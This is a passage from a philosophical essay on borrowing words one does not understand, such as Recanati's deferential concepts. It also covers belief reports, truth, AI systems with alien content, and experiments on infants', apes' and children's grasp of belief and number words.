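Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes. *Deferential Concepts* (Recanati, 2000) adapts Burge's example and imagines a woman who has no idea what arthritis is. Her doctor tells her, "You have arthritis," and she tells her husband, "I have arthritis." Keith Donnellan held that such a woman believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati holds that she believes exactly what the doctor believes, which is that she has arthritis.

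His view faces an obvious difficulty, since she seems to need the concept of arthritis to have that belief. Recanati's answer is that she lacks the doctor's concept but has another with the same content. In 1997 he introduced a "deferential operator" to describe how people form such concepts, which he writes as

Rₓ(*s*).

*s* is a word and *x* is someone who understands it. The operator turns *s* into a concept with the content that *s* has for *x*. In this case *s* is "arthritis" and *x* is the doctor, so the content of the woman's concept is arthritis.

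Recanati compares this to the words "I" and "you". When the doctor says "You have arthritis" and the woman says "I have arthritis", they refer to the same person by different rules. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking, but someone who says "I am cold" is not talking about speech. Similarly, the rule for the woman's concept involves the doctor and his word, but her belief is about her illness.

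To choose between the two views, we can imagine that doctors had always called the illness "Smith's disease". No ailment would then be called "arthritis", so the belief that Donnellan attributes to the woman would be false. But her joints would be just as inflamed, and it seems that what she told her husband would still be true. This favours Recanati. Donnellan's defenders could reply that she believes she has the ailment that the doctor *actually* calls "arthritis", a description that picks out the same illness whatever people might have called it. The two sides would still disagree about whether the doctor's word is part of what she believes or only part of how she manages to believe it.

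If Recanati is right, the clerk has the concept Rₓ(flurg), where *x* is the visitor. He can use it to report her belief, and his report will have the right content because he took the word from her.

This works only if somebody understands the word. Recanati argues that if everyone used "elm" by relying on someone else, the word would never stand for a particular kind of tree. If the visitor had picked up "flurg" from a song and nobody had ever known what it meant, the clerk's report would have no content. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objects that people often defer to others who defer in turn, in a chain with no clear end. Recanati replies that some of this deference is different. Most people can recognise water and rely on chemists only to tell them what it is made of, so "water" would have a meaning even if the chemists never settled the matter. But someone who cannot tell an elm from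 a beech needs other people to give "elm" its meaning, and the clerk likewise needs the visitor to give "flurg" its meaning.

Woodfield also objects that most people who half-understand a word do not think of themselves as quoting anyone. A traveller who knows no Czech might order "kachna" (duck) from a menu to see what arrives. She knows she is borrowing a word, whereas Burge's patient thinks he is just talking about his illness. Woodfield adds that people come to understand words gradually, but a word is either in quotation marks or not. Recanati accepts both points. In his revised theory, a word that someone picks up from others is itself a deferential concept as soon as she starts thinking with it. As she learns more, she connects it with other concepts, such as the ability to recognise the thing, until they merge into one. Recanati admits he does not know how this merging works.

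Recanati's *Précis of Oratio Obliqua, Oratio Recta* (2003) considers a father who says, "My son Antoine believes that I am a 'philtosopher'." "Philtosopher" is not an English word, but we understand the father because he is briefly using Antoine's language instead of his own. Recanati thinks that putting "Antoine believes that" in front of a sentence does not by itself change the sentence's content, any more than "it will be the case that" does. It follows that a report has no content if the sentence inside it has none. So "flurg" must have a content for the clerk's report to be true, but the clerk does not have to grasp that content.

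### Comparing the believer with the reporter

The woman with arthritis will write "arthritis" on an insurance form and ask a pharmacist for arthritis tablets. But she has no reason to rest her joints, because she does not know that the disease affects them. Her husband might correctly say that she believes she has arthritis, and someone who heard him could still be badly wrong about what she would do.

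Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) gives an account of belief reports that makes this sort of failure central. Roughly, Stich holds that a reporter who says "She believes that *p*" is comparing her state of mind with the state that would normally lead the reporter to say "*p*" sincerely. The two states can be similar in what they lead people to infer and do, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they are about. How similar they must be for the report to be true, and in which of these ways, depends on why people want to know.

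Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman who has known since her youth that someone assassinated President McKinley. As her memory fails, she still answers "McKinley was assassinated" when people ask what happened to him, but she can't say whether he is dead or what an assassination is. Most people would deny that she still believes McKinley was assassinated, but there was no particular day on which she lost the belief.

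Mrs T is a problem for Recanati. She understands "assassinated" about as poorly as the other woman understands "arthritis", so his theory seems to imply that she still has the belief. He might answer that deference takes more than repeating a word. The woman with arthritis could ask her doctor what the illness is and act on his answer, while Mrs T may no longer be able to use an explanation. The clerk is like the woman with arthritis because he can ask the visitor questions and use some of her answers.

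On Stich's account, belief reports become less reliable as the minds of the reporter and the believer grow further apart. When the clerk says "The bridge is flurg", his mental state makes him ready only to repeat the words and draw a few conclusions from them. The visitor's state may be about the same property of the same bridge, but it leads her to do many things that his does not. The mayor can use the clerk's report to find out whether she has changed her mind since yesterday, but it is almost useless for predicting what she will do next. Stich thought that scientific psychology should not describe people by the content of their beliefs, partly because such descriptions fail for young children and people with severe mental illness.

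Stich's account explains well why reports in borrowed words can be unhelpful, but it doesn't show that they are false. If a patient asks whether two specialists agree that she has a left bundle branch block, a receptionist who has no idea what that is can give her a true and useful answer.

### Quoting a sentence and endorsing an oracle

If the clerk doubts that "flurg" means anything, he can say instead, "She accepts the sentence 'The bridge is flurg.'" He then only needs to have heard her correctly. But this report is about a sentence and leaves out what she believes about the bridge. The logician Alonzo Church's translation argument shows the difference. If we translate "She accepts the sentence 'The bridge is long'" into German, we leave the quoted words in English, and a German speaker who knows no English learns nothing about any bridge. If we translate "She believes that the bridge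 is long" instead, he learns what she believes about the bridge.

The clerk can also endorse what the visitor says without repeating it. People often do this with statements they have not heard, as when a juror says, "Everything the witness told the police is true." Someone who trusts an oracle might say, "Whatever the oracle says is true," and mean to include sentences that only the oracle understands.

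Such sentences cause trouble for deflationary theories of truth. On these theories, there is no more to the truth of "Snow is white" than snow's being white. We have the word "true" mainly because it saves us from making long lists. "Whatever the oracle says is true" is short for a list that begins:

- If the oracle says "Snow is white", then snow is white.
- If the oracle says "The river is rising", then the river is rising.

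The list has a line for every sentence the oracle might utter. The clerk can't complete the line for "The bridge is flurg", because he has to write the part after "then" in his own words and he has no words for "flurg".

Hartry Field, who defends a deflationary theory of truth, holds that in the most basic sense, to call a sentence true is to call it true as one understands it. In that sense, the clerk cannot call the visitor's sentence true if he doesn't understand it at all. He could extend "true" to other people's sentences by counting a sentence as true if it translates into a true sentence of his own. But if "flurg" has no translation, then neither "The bridge is flurg" nor "The bridge is not flurg" would be true, and the visitor could never be right about whether the bridge is flurg.

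He could also leave such lines off the list, but he would then lose some conclusions that are in plain English. Suppose the oracle says, "The bridge is flurg," and then, "If the bridge is flurg, it will collapse tonight." A clerk who believes that everything she says is true should conclude that the bridge will collapse tonight, because anything that follows logically from true sentences is also true. If his endorsement did not cover sentences containing "flurg", he would have no basis for this conclusion, which might save lives.

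A better option, which Field also considers, is to treat the foreign sentence as an addition to one's own language. The clerk then borrows the visitor's word and completes the line with "the bridge is flurg". The natural explanation for why his word has the same content as hers is that it stands for the same property, because he got it from her. But deflationists usually hope to explain truth without a theory of how words come to stand for things. Their opponents think that a sentence is true because of how its words relate to the world. They can apply "true" to the visitor's sentences without any special arrangement, though they still have to say what that relation is.

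### What the clerk can infer

The following analysis of the clerk's report assumes that "flurg" has a content, and that the visitor is sincere and uses the word consistently.

Sperber describes how people reason about beliefs they do not share. Mary knows that Peter believes the Earth is flat. She takes "The Earth is flat" out of her belief about Peter for a moment, combines it with "Nothing flat is spherical", and gets "The Earth is not spherical". She then puts the result back and concludes that Peter believes the Earth is not spherical. The clerk can do the same with "She believes that the bridge is flurg." Even if he doesn't trust the visitor at all, he can infer that:

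- there is something that she believes about the bridge;
- if the bridge is flurg, she is right, and if it is not, she is wrong;
- if a second visitor believes that the bridge is flurg, and uses the word as she does, the two of them agree;
- if she also believes that nothing flurg can carry a lorry, and has put the two beliefs together, she believes that the bridge cannot carry a lorry.

The last conclusion contains no borrowed words, so the clerk can use it to make a prediction. If she needs to cross the river in a lorry, she will probably look for another bridge.

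If he also trusts her, he can drop "she believes that" and draw conclusions about the bridge:

- The bridge is flurg.
- At least one thing is flurg.
- If she is also right that nothing flurg can carry a lorry, the bridge cannot carry a lorry.

He can now close the bridge to lorries without knowing what is wrong with it. How confident he should be depends on how far he trusts each of her statements. Suppose he thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she is right about the bridge and a 90 per cent chance that she is right about lorries. The chance that she has made at least one mistake is no more than 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, so he should be at least 85 per cent confident in the conclusion. If an argument used ten borrowed premises, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the same calculation would give a minimum of only 50 per cent. Someone who understood the premises might have good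 reason to be much more confident, because they could check them or see that some supported others.

Even if the clerk trusts the visitor completely, there is much he cannot work out. He cannot tell whether the next bridge along the river is flurg, or whether a coat of paint would stop this one from being flurg. If the visitor says that the bridge is also "dreel", he cannot tell whether she has given him a second reason to close it or the same reason in another word. Someone who didn't know the words "eye doctor" and "ophthalmologist" would have the same problem if he heard that Peter was both.

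He may also fail to notice that two of her beliefs conflict. Suppose she also calls the bridge "brint", and nothing can be both flurg and brint, just as nothing can be both round and square. If she had said "The bridge is not flurg", the word "not" would have alerted him. But he doesn't understand "brint", so he writes both statements in his notebook and believes them. Sperber warns about this risk. The clerk can discover the conflict only if it leads to a contradiction in words he understands. If the visitor later tells him that everything brint can carry a lorry, he can work out that the bridge both can and cannot carry one. He then knows that at least one of her four statements is false, but not which.

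The assumption that she uses "flurg" consistently also matters. Someone who didn't know that "bank" has two meanings might hear that Ann keeps her money in a bank and that the bank is muddy after rain, and conclude that Ann's money gets dirty. Most English speakers would see the mistake, but if "flurg" meant one thing for bridges and another for pebbles, the clerk could make the same kind of mistake and have no way to see it.

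### Alien content in a data set and on a map

Philosophers have also asked what people could do if an artificial system had contents that they lacked. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes a community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system a wide range of data, such as medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. The system finds what it classifies as the crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. It might also be something that does not fit "disease", "violence" or any other human category. In that case the system would have alien content, meaning content that human beings do not, or cannot, express.

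In this example, people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever's other example is an AI system that makes maps and is free to redesign its methods. It might adopt strange projections, combine distances with dates and political relations, and use symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols on the map. Eventually, people might not recognise its products as maps.

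Eklund thinks the falling-lifespans example is much less alien than it looks. He compares it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed by then. "Grue" is an odd predicate, and others may be too odd for people ever to learn, but they would still be predicates. A new predicate does not make a language alien in his sense, but a language might be alien if it had something other than sentences that can be true or false.

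The maps might be alien in this stricter sense, but their strange appearance does not prove it, just as it did not for the "flat" language whose words all belong to one category. Eklund adds that Cappelen and Dever have not examined whether their more extreme examples are possible.

"Flurg" is also only a predicate, but the clerk's troubles with it show that even this mild kind of unfamiliarity can be serious for someone who has to act on what he hears. He can miss a contradiction even though every sentence in his notebook has a familiar structure.

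Cappelen and Dever doubt that translation would always be possible in such cases. As with "flurg", an interpreter who uses Davidson's method may find that none of her own categories matches the speaker's. She may not be able to apply the method to an AI system at all, because the system may have nothing enough like beliefs and desires. They propose two alternatives, which they call bridging and integration.

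### Bridging

Bridging means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. In easy cases, the two contents are similar or one contains part of the other. A description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows, but we can still learn from it that there is a horse in the foreground.

When no statement with similar content is available, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one with a similar role. Someone who says "Ouch!" expresses pain but does not state anything, so no statement has the same content. But "I am in pain" is a good counterpart, because a listener can respond to it in much the same way. Cappelen and Dever say that such matches may not strictly count as communication, but are close enough to be useful.

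The clerk could do this by replacing "flurg" with "likely to crack under a heavy load". He understands this phrase, unlike "flurg", so he can use it to ask sensible questions and notice contradictions. But it may be the wrong phrase. If the visitor is actually worried that flurg bridges gradually poison the river, he might reinforce the bridge, reopen it and think he has dealt with her warning.

To choose a good counterpart, people need to know what role a content plays for the system that has it. Cappelen and Dever suggest a way to find out, using economic recessions as an analogy. Creatures that lived by barter would have no banks or interest rates, but they could still have a recession, because their economic activity could slow down. They would not be in a recession just because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, people could ask what contents are for, such as guiding action, and look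 for whatever does that job in the AI system.

If it is unclear what plays this role, Cappelen and Dever recommend moving to a more general question, such as why anything with that role should count as content. They see no limit to how many times people might have to do this. Eklund objects that if each fact about meaning depended on a further fact at a higher level, the chain of dependence would be endless, which many philosophers think is impossible. He would prefer one general theory of meaning, with more specific theories for particular languages. Either way, people would need to know a lot about how an AI system worked before they could tell a good counterpart from a bad one.

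### Integration

Integration means acquiring the alien content by joining the practice of those who use it. The researchers could introduce the word "gloobish" for the factor the AI system has found and start using it themselves. Cappelen and Dever point out that the researchers could do this in two ways, only one of which would make the content part of their language.

They could define "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but they would learn little from it. Similarly, someone who knew no Greek could define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, but he would learn no more than he would by quoting the Greek words. Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the reference to the source is part of the word's meaning.

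The researchers could instead rely on the system to fix what "gloobish" means without making the system part of the meaning. If the system has picked out a property P, "gloobish" simply means P. Cappelen and Dever call this metasemantic deference. It differs from the easy definition much as Donnellan and Recanati differ on arthritis. Under metasemantic deference, the researchers can truly say that the birds would have been gloobish even if nobody had built the system. The easy definition, taken literally, makes that claim false, since there would have been no red light to flash.

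Integration requires metasemantic deference, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can defer in this way just by deciding to. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her as a person who knows more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything in the ordinary sense. The relation that lets one person borrow another's word may also fail to hold between a person and an AI system. If words get their meaning from causal contact with other users, interacting with the system for long enough might suffice. But if they get it from conventions of truthfulness and trust, integration may be impossible, because the system may be unable to take part in them.

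Recanati's claim that deference must end with someone who understands the word adds to the difficulty. The woman can borrow "arthritis" because her doctor knows what arthritis is. When the researchers borrow "gloobish", there may be nobody who understands it. The word could still stand for something, just as doctors sometimes name a syndrome from a pattern of symptoms before anyone knows the cause. But the researchers would then have to find out what they had named, since the system could not explain it to them.

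## How apes, infants and children deal with concepts they lack

Chimpanzees in zoos and infants at home live among adults who have many concepts they lack. A chimpanzee cannot borrow its keeper's word "vaccine" or ask her what it means, but it may still need to predict what she will do next. Psychologists have studied how animals and infants make such predictions, and how children, who can borrow words, come to understand words they at first only repeat.

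### A stand-in for belief

Infants may lack the concept of belief. Psychologists often test for it with the Sally–Anne task, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and go for a walk. While Sally is away, a doll called Anne moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will think the marble is. Children under about four usually choose the box, where the marble really is, and older children choose the basket.

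Much younger children seem to do better when nobody asks them a question. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes an influential 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon with 15-month-old infants. An actor hid a toy, and it moved to a new place while she was away. The infants looked longer when she searched the new place than when she searched the old one. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so these infants seem to have expected her to act on her false belief.

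Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that an infant could do this without the concept of belief. They imagine a woman called Sinéad who has no idea what a toxin is but treats foul-smelling food as dangerous. Because toxic food often smells foul, she avoids a good deal of it. She represents smells, and this lets her track toxicity. Butterfill and Apperly look for something that could stand in for belief in the same way. They describe an imaginary creature called Lucky, who understands other agents through four principles:

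1. Some bodily movements have goals. Lucky can see that a reaching movement is for getting the melon, without any idea of what an intention is.
2. An agent encounters an object when it is near enough, well lit and not behind a barrier. She cannot act on an object that she has never encountered.
3. An agent registers an object at the place where she most recently encountered it. If it is no longer there, her attempts to get it will fail.
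4. An agent acts as if the object were where she registers it.

Suppose a woman puts a melon in a green box and leaves, and someone moves it to a yellow box. Lucky expects her to reach into the green box because she last encountered the melon there. Someone with the concept of belief would make the same prediction.

A registration is much simpler than a belief, because it relates only an agent, an object and a place. Beliefs can be about anything, including other beliefs, and they combine in too many ways to list. Butterfill and Apperly therefore think that tracking registrations could be quick and effortless, and that adults may do it too. In one experiment they cite, adults took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker had a false belief about where it was, although the onlooker was irrelevant to their task. But in another, adults answered unexpected questions about someone's belief more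 slowly than questions about reality, as if they had to work out the answer. Both results make sense if adults have a fast way of tracking beliefs and a slower one that uses the concept of belief.

A creature like Lucky can also track thoughts that it could never have. If a keeper puts a contract in a drawer and a colleague moves it, a chimpanzee that can recognise the sheet of paper could predict that the keeper will open the drawer, even if it has no concept of a contract. But it could not predict that she will phone a lawyer when she finds the drawer empty, since she does so only because the paper is a contract. Similarly, the visitor's hearers know where she will look for the grey pebble without knowing what "flurg" means.

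### Mistakes about identity

Registration is a poor substitute for belief when someone fails to realise that two names refer to the same person. In Butterfill and Apperly's example, Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore. Charly is Samantha, but Mitch does not know this, so it does not follow that he believes Samantha is in Baltimore. He may look for Samantha somewhere else.

Lucky cannot make sense of this. A registration relates Mitch to the woman herself, not to a way of thinking about her. If Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore and Charly is Samantha, then he registers Samantha in Baltimore, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. Lucky will therefore expect Mitch to look for Samantha in Baltimore. Lucky also cannot understand someone hunting for a unicorn, because there is no unicorn for the hunter to register.

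Researchers can use these failures to find out which method an infant or an animal uses. Butterfill and Apperly propose an experiment with a puppet that looks like one person from the left and another from the right. An onlooker who has seen each side separately might believe there are two puppets, so after the puppet leaves, she might reach behind a screen for the second one. An infant who tracks only registrations should be surprised by this, while an infant who understands her mistake should not be.

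An earlier experiment with toy penguins seemed to show that infants of 18 months do understand such mistakes. One penguin came apart, so a person could hide a key in it, and the other did not. The two looked identical when the first was in one piece. The infants seemed to expect an onlooker to mistake the first penguin for the second. Butterfill and Apperly reply that the infants could have succeeded by thinking only about kinds of penguin. The onlooker sees what looks like a solid penguin and knows that there is always one of each kind, so she expects the penguin hidden under a cover to be hollow. This reasoning does not involve confusing one particular penguin with another.

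Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported more direct evidence for the limit in 2013. They found that people's first glances showed they anticipated what an agent would do when it had a false belief about an object's location, but not when it was mistaken about an object's identity. This was true even of adults, who easily answered questions about mistakes of identity. Butterfill and Apperly predict this pattern, but researchers have had great difficulty replicating experiments that measure such glances, as toddler studies show.

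### False-belief tests with apes

Until 2016, apes had shown no reliable sign of passing a false-belief test. That year Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick, the attacker leaves the haystack and runs off. The researchers recorded where the apes looked after the man returned but before he struck either haystack. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man would expect to find his attacker. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man would wrongly expect the stone to be.

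If the apes had been choosing at random, a result at least as good as 17 out of 22 would have occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. The attacker and the stone had left the scene by the time the man searched, so the apes were not just looking at where something really was. But *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) points out that the apes could have passed by expecting the man to go to the last place where he saw the object, which is very close to Lucky's fourth principle.

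Krupenye's group ruled out one simpler explanation in 2019. They gave some apes a barrier that looked solid from a distance but could be seen through from close up, and gave others a barrier that really was solid. Both groups then watched the same film, in which an object moved while a man stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had used the solid barrier looked where the man would search if he had a false belief. Since the film was the same, the apes must have used their own experience to work out what he could see. But this does not show whether they were tracking registration or belief, because whether someone has encountered an object also depends on whether they could see it.

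Buttelmann and colleagues tested whether apes could use what they knew about a person's beliefs to help him. They trained 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to unlock two boxes. A man put an object in one box, and an assistant then moved it to the other and locked both. The man watched the move for half the apes and was out of the room for the other half. He then tried to open the box he had used, now empty. If he had missed the move, he presumably wanted the object, so the helpful response was to unlock the other box. If he had seen the move, he must have wanted the empty box for some other reason.

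The apes unlocked the box containing the object in 76.5 per cent of trials (about 4.6 in six) when the man had missed the move and 53.1 per cent (about 3.2 in six) when he had seen it. They did clearly better than chance in the first case but chose each box about equally often in the second. An ape could have produced this pattern by noticing only that the man did not know where the object was. Buttelmann and colleagues raise this possibility, because apes are known to be good at telling who has seen what, and conclude only that apes may have some basic understanding that people act on their beliefs.

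Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed a less generous interpretation of primate minds in 2016. They think other primates can represent a person as aware of something only if the animal itself takes it to be true. On their account, a monkey that sees a woman watch a lemon go into a box expects her to look for it there. If the lemon then moves while her back is turned, she is no longer aware of where it is, and the monkey has no expectation about where she will look. Rhesus monkeys have behaved this way in experiments. They looked longer when a person who knew the food's location reached for the wrong place, but showed no expectation about where a person with a false belief would reach.

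This is even less than Lucky has, since a registration can be wrong and still lead to a prediction. The film studies count against Martin and Santos's view of great apes, because the apes expected a mistaken man to do something in particular, but they do not show that apes have the concept of belief. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that the films were based on a test designed for infants who cannot yet speak, so if infants can pass that test by tracking registrations, so can apes. None of these experiments tested whether apes understand mistakes about identity, and until one does, registration is the safer explanation of the apes' success.

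### Bonobos and an ignorant partner

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, studied a simpler ability, recognising that someone does not know something. A bonobo watched a person hide food under one of several cups, and would get the food if its human partner could find it. On some trials the partner also saw where the food went, and on others he did not. A bonobo that understood the difference should point more often, and sooner, for the ignorant partner. According to the abstract, quoted by Bownds (2025), the bonobos did both.

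According to Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*, there were 24 trials in each condition. When their partner was ignorant, the bonobos pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner and in about 20 per cent more trials. But the study had only three bonobos, and the psychologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin reports that larger samples of apes, whose previous experience could not have helped them, did not adjust their communication in this way. He suggests that doing so spontaneously might be unique to humans.

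Even if other bonobos do the same, Lucky could match them. Her second principle implies that a partner who has not encountered the food cannot reach for it, so pointing it out is useful. A bonobo with a fuller concept of ignorance would also know, for example, that an ignorant partner might look for clues or guess correctly by luck. The pointing experiment was not designed to test for this knowledge.

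### Attempts to repeat the infant studies

Scott and Baillargeon (2017) argue in *Early False-Belief Understanding* that children understand false beliefs in their first year. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) list many findings since 2005 that seem to support some early understanding, but contrast them with the finding that young three-year-olds fail questions about beliefs. In one of the best-known studies of early understanding, Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2007) examined where 25-month-olds look before an agent reaches for a ball. Most looked where an agent with a false belief would reach. However, the study reported data from only 20 children, as *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* points out.

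An attempt to repeat that study in two laboratories failed, although some of the original researchers took part. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four different tests. The anticipatory looking and helping results did not match earlier findings, and children who did well on one test were no more likely to do well on another. If all four tests had measured the same understanding of belief, the scores should have been related.

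ManyBabies 2, a large group of laboratories that included researchers on both sides of the dispute, then decided to start with something easier than false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults move their eyes differently when an agent knows something than when the agent does not. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, includes the full manuscript.

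The participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In four introductory films, the bear always followed the mouse to its box. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched this or was behind a door and came back only when the mouse was in its final hiding place. The bear then entered the tunnel, the picture froze for four seconds, and the researchers recorded which exit the participants looked at. Participants who tracked what the bear knew should look more at the exit by the mouse's box when the bear had seen where the mouse went.

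Of the time adults spent looking at either exit, they spent an estimated 58 per cent on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was and 38 per cent when it did not. For toddlers the shares were about 56 and 66 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Toddlers' looking-time data favoured a difference between the conditions by about 21 to 1, so it would be hard to dismiss as noise. But the direction of their first looks did not clearly differ between the conditions.

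While the mouse was changing boxes, adults glanced back and forth between the mouse and the bear more often when the bear was watching. Toddlers did not, so many may have followed the mouse without noticing what the bear could see. The researchers warn that their film was more complicated than a test of knowledge requires, because they wanted to use the same events later to test false belief. The result therefore does not show that toddlers can't tell a knowledgeable agent from an ignorant one. But it makes it hard to rely on small studies of anticipatory looking as evidence that younger infants understand something more difficult.

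### Prediction without the concept

It is still uncertain how well apes and infants track beliefs, but a mind could track them without the concept of belief. Most infants acquire that concept within a few years and apes may never acquire it, but a mind can use registration in either case. Butterfill and Apperly do not assume that registration develops into the concept of belief, and think the two may remain separate throughout a person's life. Someone who will never grasp a thought can therefore still predict some of what it leads people to do.

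Lucky can predict where people will search in new cases, but she cannot say what they believe or ask whether it is true. The town clerk who borrows the word "flurg" has the opposite abilities. He can report what the visitor believes about the bridge and draw conclusions from it, but he cannot predict what she will say about the next bridge.

A stand-in is only as reliable as its connection to what it stands for. If Sinéad moves to a place with a deadly mushroom that smells delicious, her method will fail, and she won't be able to tell from the smell. She also can't wonder whether some toxins have no smell, because she has no concept of a toxin. She may eventually notice that people who eat the mushroom die, and avoid it too, but only as an exception to her rule about bad smells. She would have no way to tell which food would be the next exception.

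### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Children often go further than Sinéad, because they come to grasp words that they once only repeated. Fodor, who also thought that every mind is closed to some truths, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that they cannot do this by learning new basic concepts. His argument is roughly:

1. To learn a concept, a person must form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it on examples.
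2. She can form a hypothesis only from concepts she already has.
3. The right hypothesis must contain the concept she is learning, or other concepts that add up to it.
4. So before she learns the concept, she already has it or the parts to build it from.

Suppose the visitor's hearers work out that "flurg" means "would crack if heated". To test that hypothesis, they must already have the concepts of cracking and heating. They learn which concept her word stands for, but they could already think that a pebble would crack if heated. If "flurg" stands for something they cannot build from their own concepts, they can never form the right hypothesis, however many pebbles she sorts for them.

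If Fodor is right, people can learn endless new combinations of the concepts they already have, but nothing else. Fodor also held that few everyday concepts are built from simpler ones, since philosophers have rarely managed to define them. Together, these claims suggest that people are born with an enormous number of concepts, perhaps even "carburettor", which most philosophers find incredible. He allowed that a concept might appear in some other way, such as when an experience triggers it or a blow to the head changes the brain, but he did not count this as learning.

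### How children learn number words

The psychologist Susan Carey answers Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), using number as her main example. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but have little idea what the words mean. They know them as a list, as they might know "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". The words are placeholders, and the child distinguishes "four" from "five" only by their positions in the list.

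Researchers find out what the words mean to a child with a task known as "give me N", which the psychologist Karen Wynn used in influential studies around 1990. They put a pile of toys in front of the child and ask her for one, two or some other number. In a common version, a child knows "two" if she gives two toys on at least two out of three requests and does not usually give two when they ask for another number. Children pass through the same stages, at ages that vary a good deal:

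- At first, a child gives a handful or a single toy whatever number the researchers ask for.
- At around two to two and a half, she gives one toy for "one" and several for every other number.
- Over the following months, she learns "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", one word at a time.
- At around three and a half, she can suddenly give five, six or any other number she can count to, usually by counting out the toys.

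A child at the second stage may count five toys correctly and then hand over a fistful when someone asks for five. She can count without understanding that counting is a way to find out how many there are.

Carey explains the last step by the abilities children have before they learn to count. Infants can keep track of up to about three objects individually. In one experiment, infants of 10 to 12 months watched someone put crackers into two buckets one at a time, then crawled to one of the buckets. They preferred two crackers to one and three to two, but chose at random between two and four, apparently because four was too many to track. Infants also have a rough sense of larger quantities. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. Neither ability gives them the concept of exactly seven.

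On Carey's account, the child first uses her memory for small groups to give meaning to "one", "two" and "three". She then notices that each of these words stands for one more object than the word before it. Finally, she generalises this to the rest of the list, so "seven", which had been only the word between "six" and "eight", now stands for exactly seven things. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

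Fodor's defenders, including the philosopher Georges Rey, reply that the child's generalisation is itself a hypothesis. To form it, she needs concepts such as "next", "one more" and "group", and seven is just the number you get by starting with one and adding one more six times. On this view, she has combined concepts she already had, as Fodor said she must.

Carey can answer part of this reply. The two-year-old could not tell seven toys from eight or draw any conclusion from there being seven, so she did not have the concept "seven" in any useful sense, even if she had its parts. Her ability to track objects and her memory for lists were also separate until the list of words connected them. But Fodor's argument still limits Carey's account, because reciting the list would not have helped the child if she had been unable to represent one thing following another, or a group with one more member.

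### Whether the count list is enough

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised another problem in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006). By the child's rule, the next word stands for one more, but she can't work out from the rule how the list continues. Suppose one language's list goes "eight, nine, ten, eleven", and another's starts again after "nine" with "none, one, two", as the hours on a clock do after twelve. In the second language, a group of ten things is "none", and a group of eleven is "one". A child who has heard the words only up to "nine" has the same evidence in both languages, and the rule fits both. To choose the ordinary numbers, she would have to know that they never start again, which is part of what she was supposed to be learning.

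The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that the child already knows enough to reject the second language. Before she understands counting, she knows that "one" applies to a single toy and not to a pile, so she would refuse to call eleven toys "one". This is a good reply to Rips's example, but it would not work if the list went back to a number in the middle instead of to "one". If "fifty" came after "ninety-nine", it would stand for both fifty things and a hundred, and a child who has only just learned to count has no other idea of fifty to compare it with.

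Another reply is that every generalisation from examples has this problem. Every emerald anyone has seen fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but people still learn that emeralds are green. Children might likewise prefer the simplest rule that fits. In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of a learner that favours simple rules. They gave it number words paired with groups of objects, and it went through much the same stages as children. It could also learn a list of number words that started again, if the examples supported one. But the researchers had to supply the basic operations from which it built its rules. The model shows that a learner can find the right rule among those it is able to form, which Fodor never denied.

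Later experiments suggest that children take longer to grasp the rule than Carey supposed. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported in 2012 that many children who passed the "give me N" task could not say whether a box of five toys would contain six or seven after someone added one. Other studies found that children typically don't understand that they can always add one to a number until they are five or six. Passing the task may therefore show that a child has learned a procedure for handing over toys. If so, the sudden insight at three and a half is less impressive, and the number words may remain partly placeholders for another two years.

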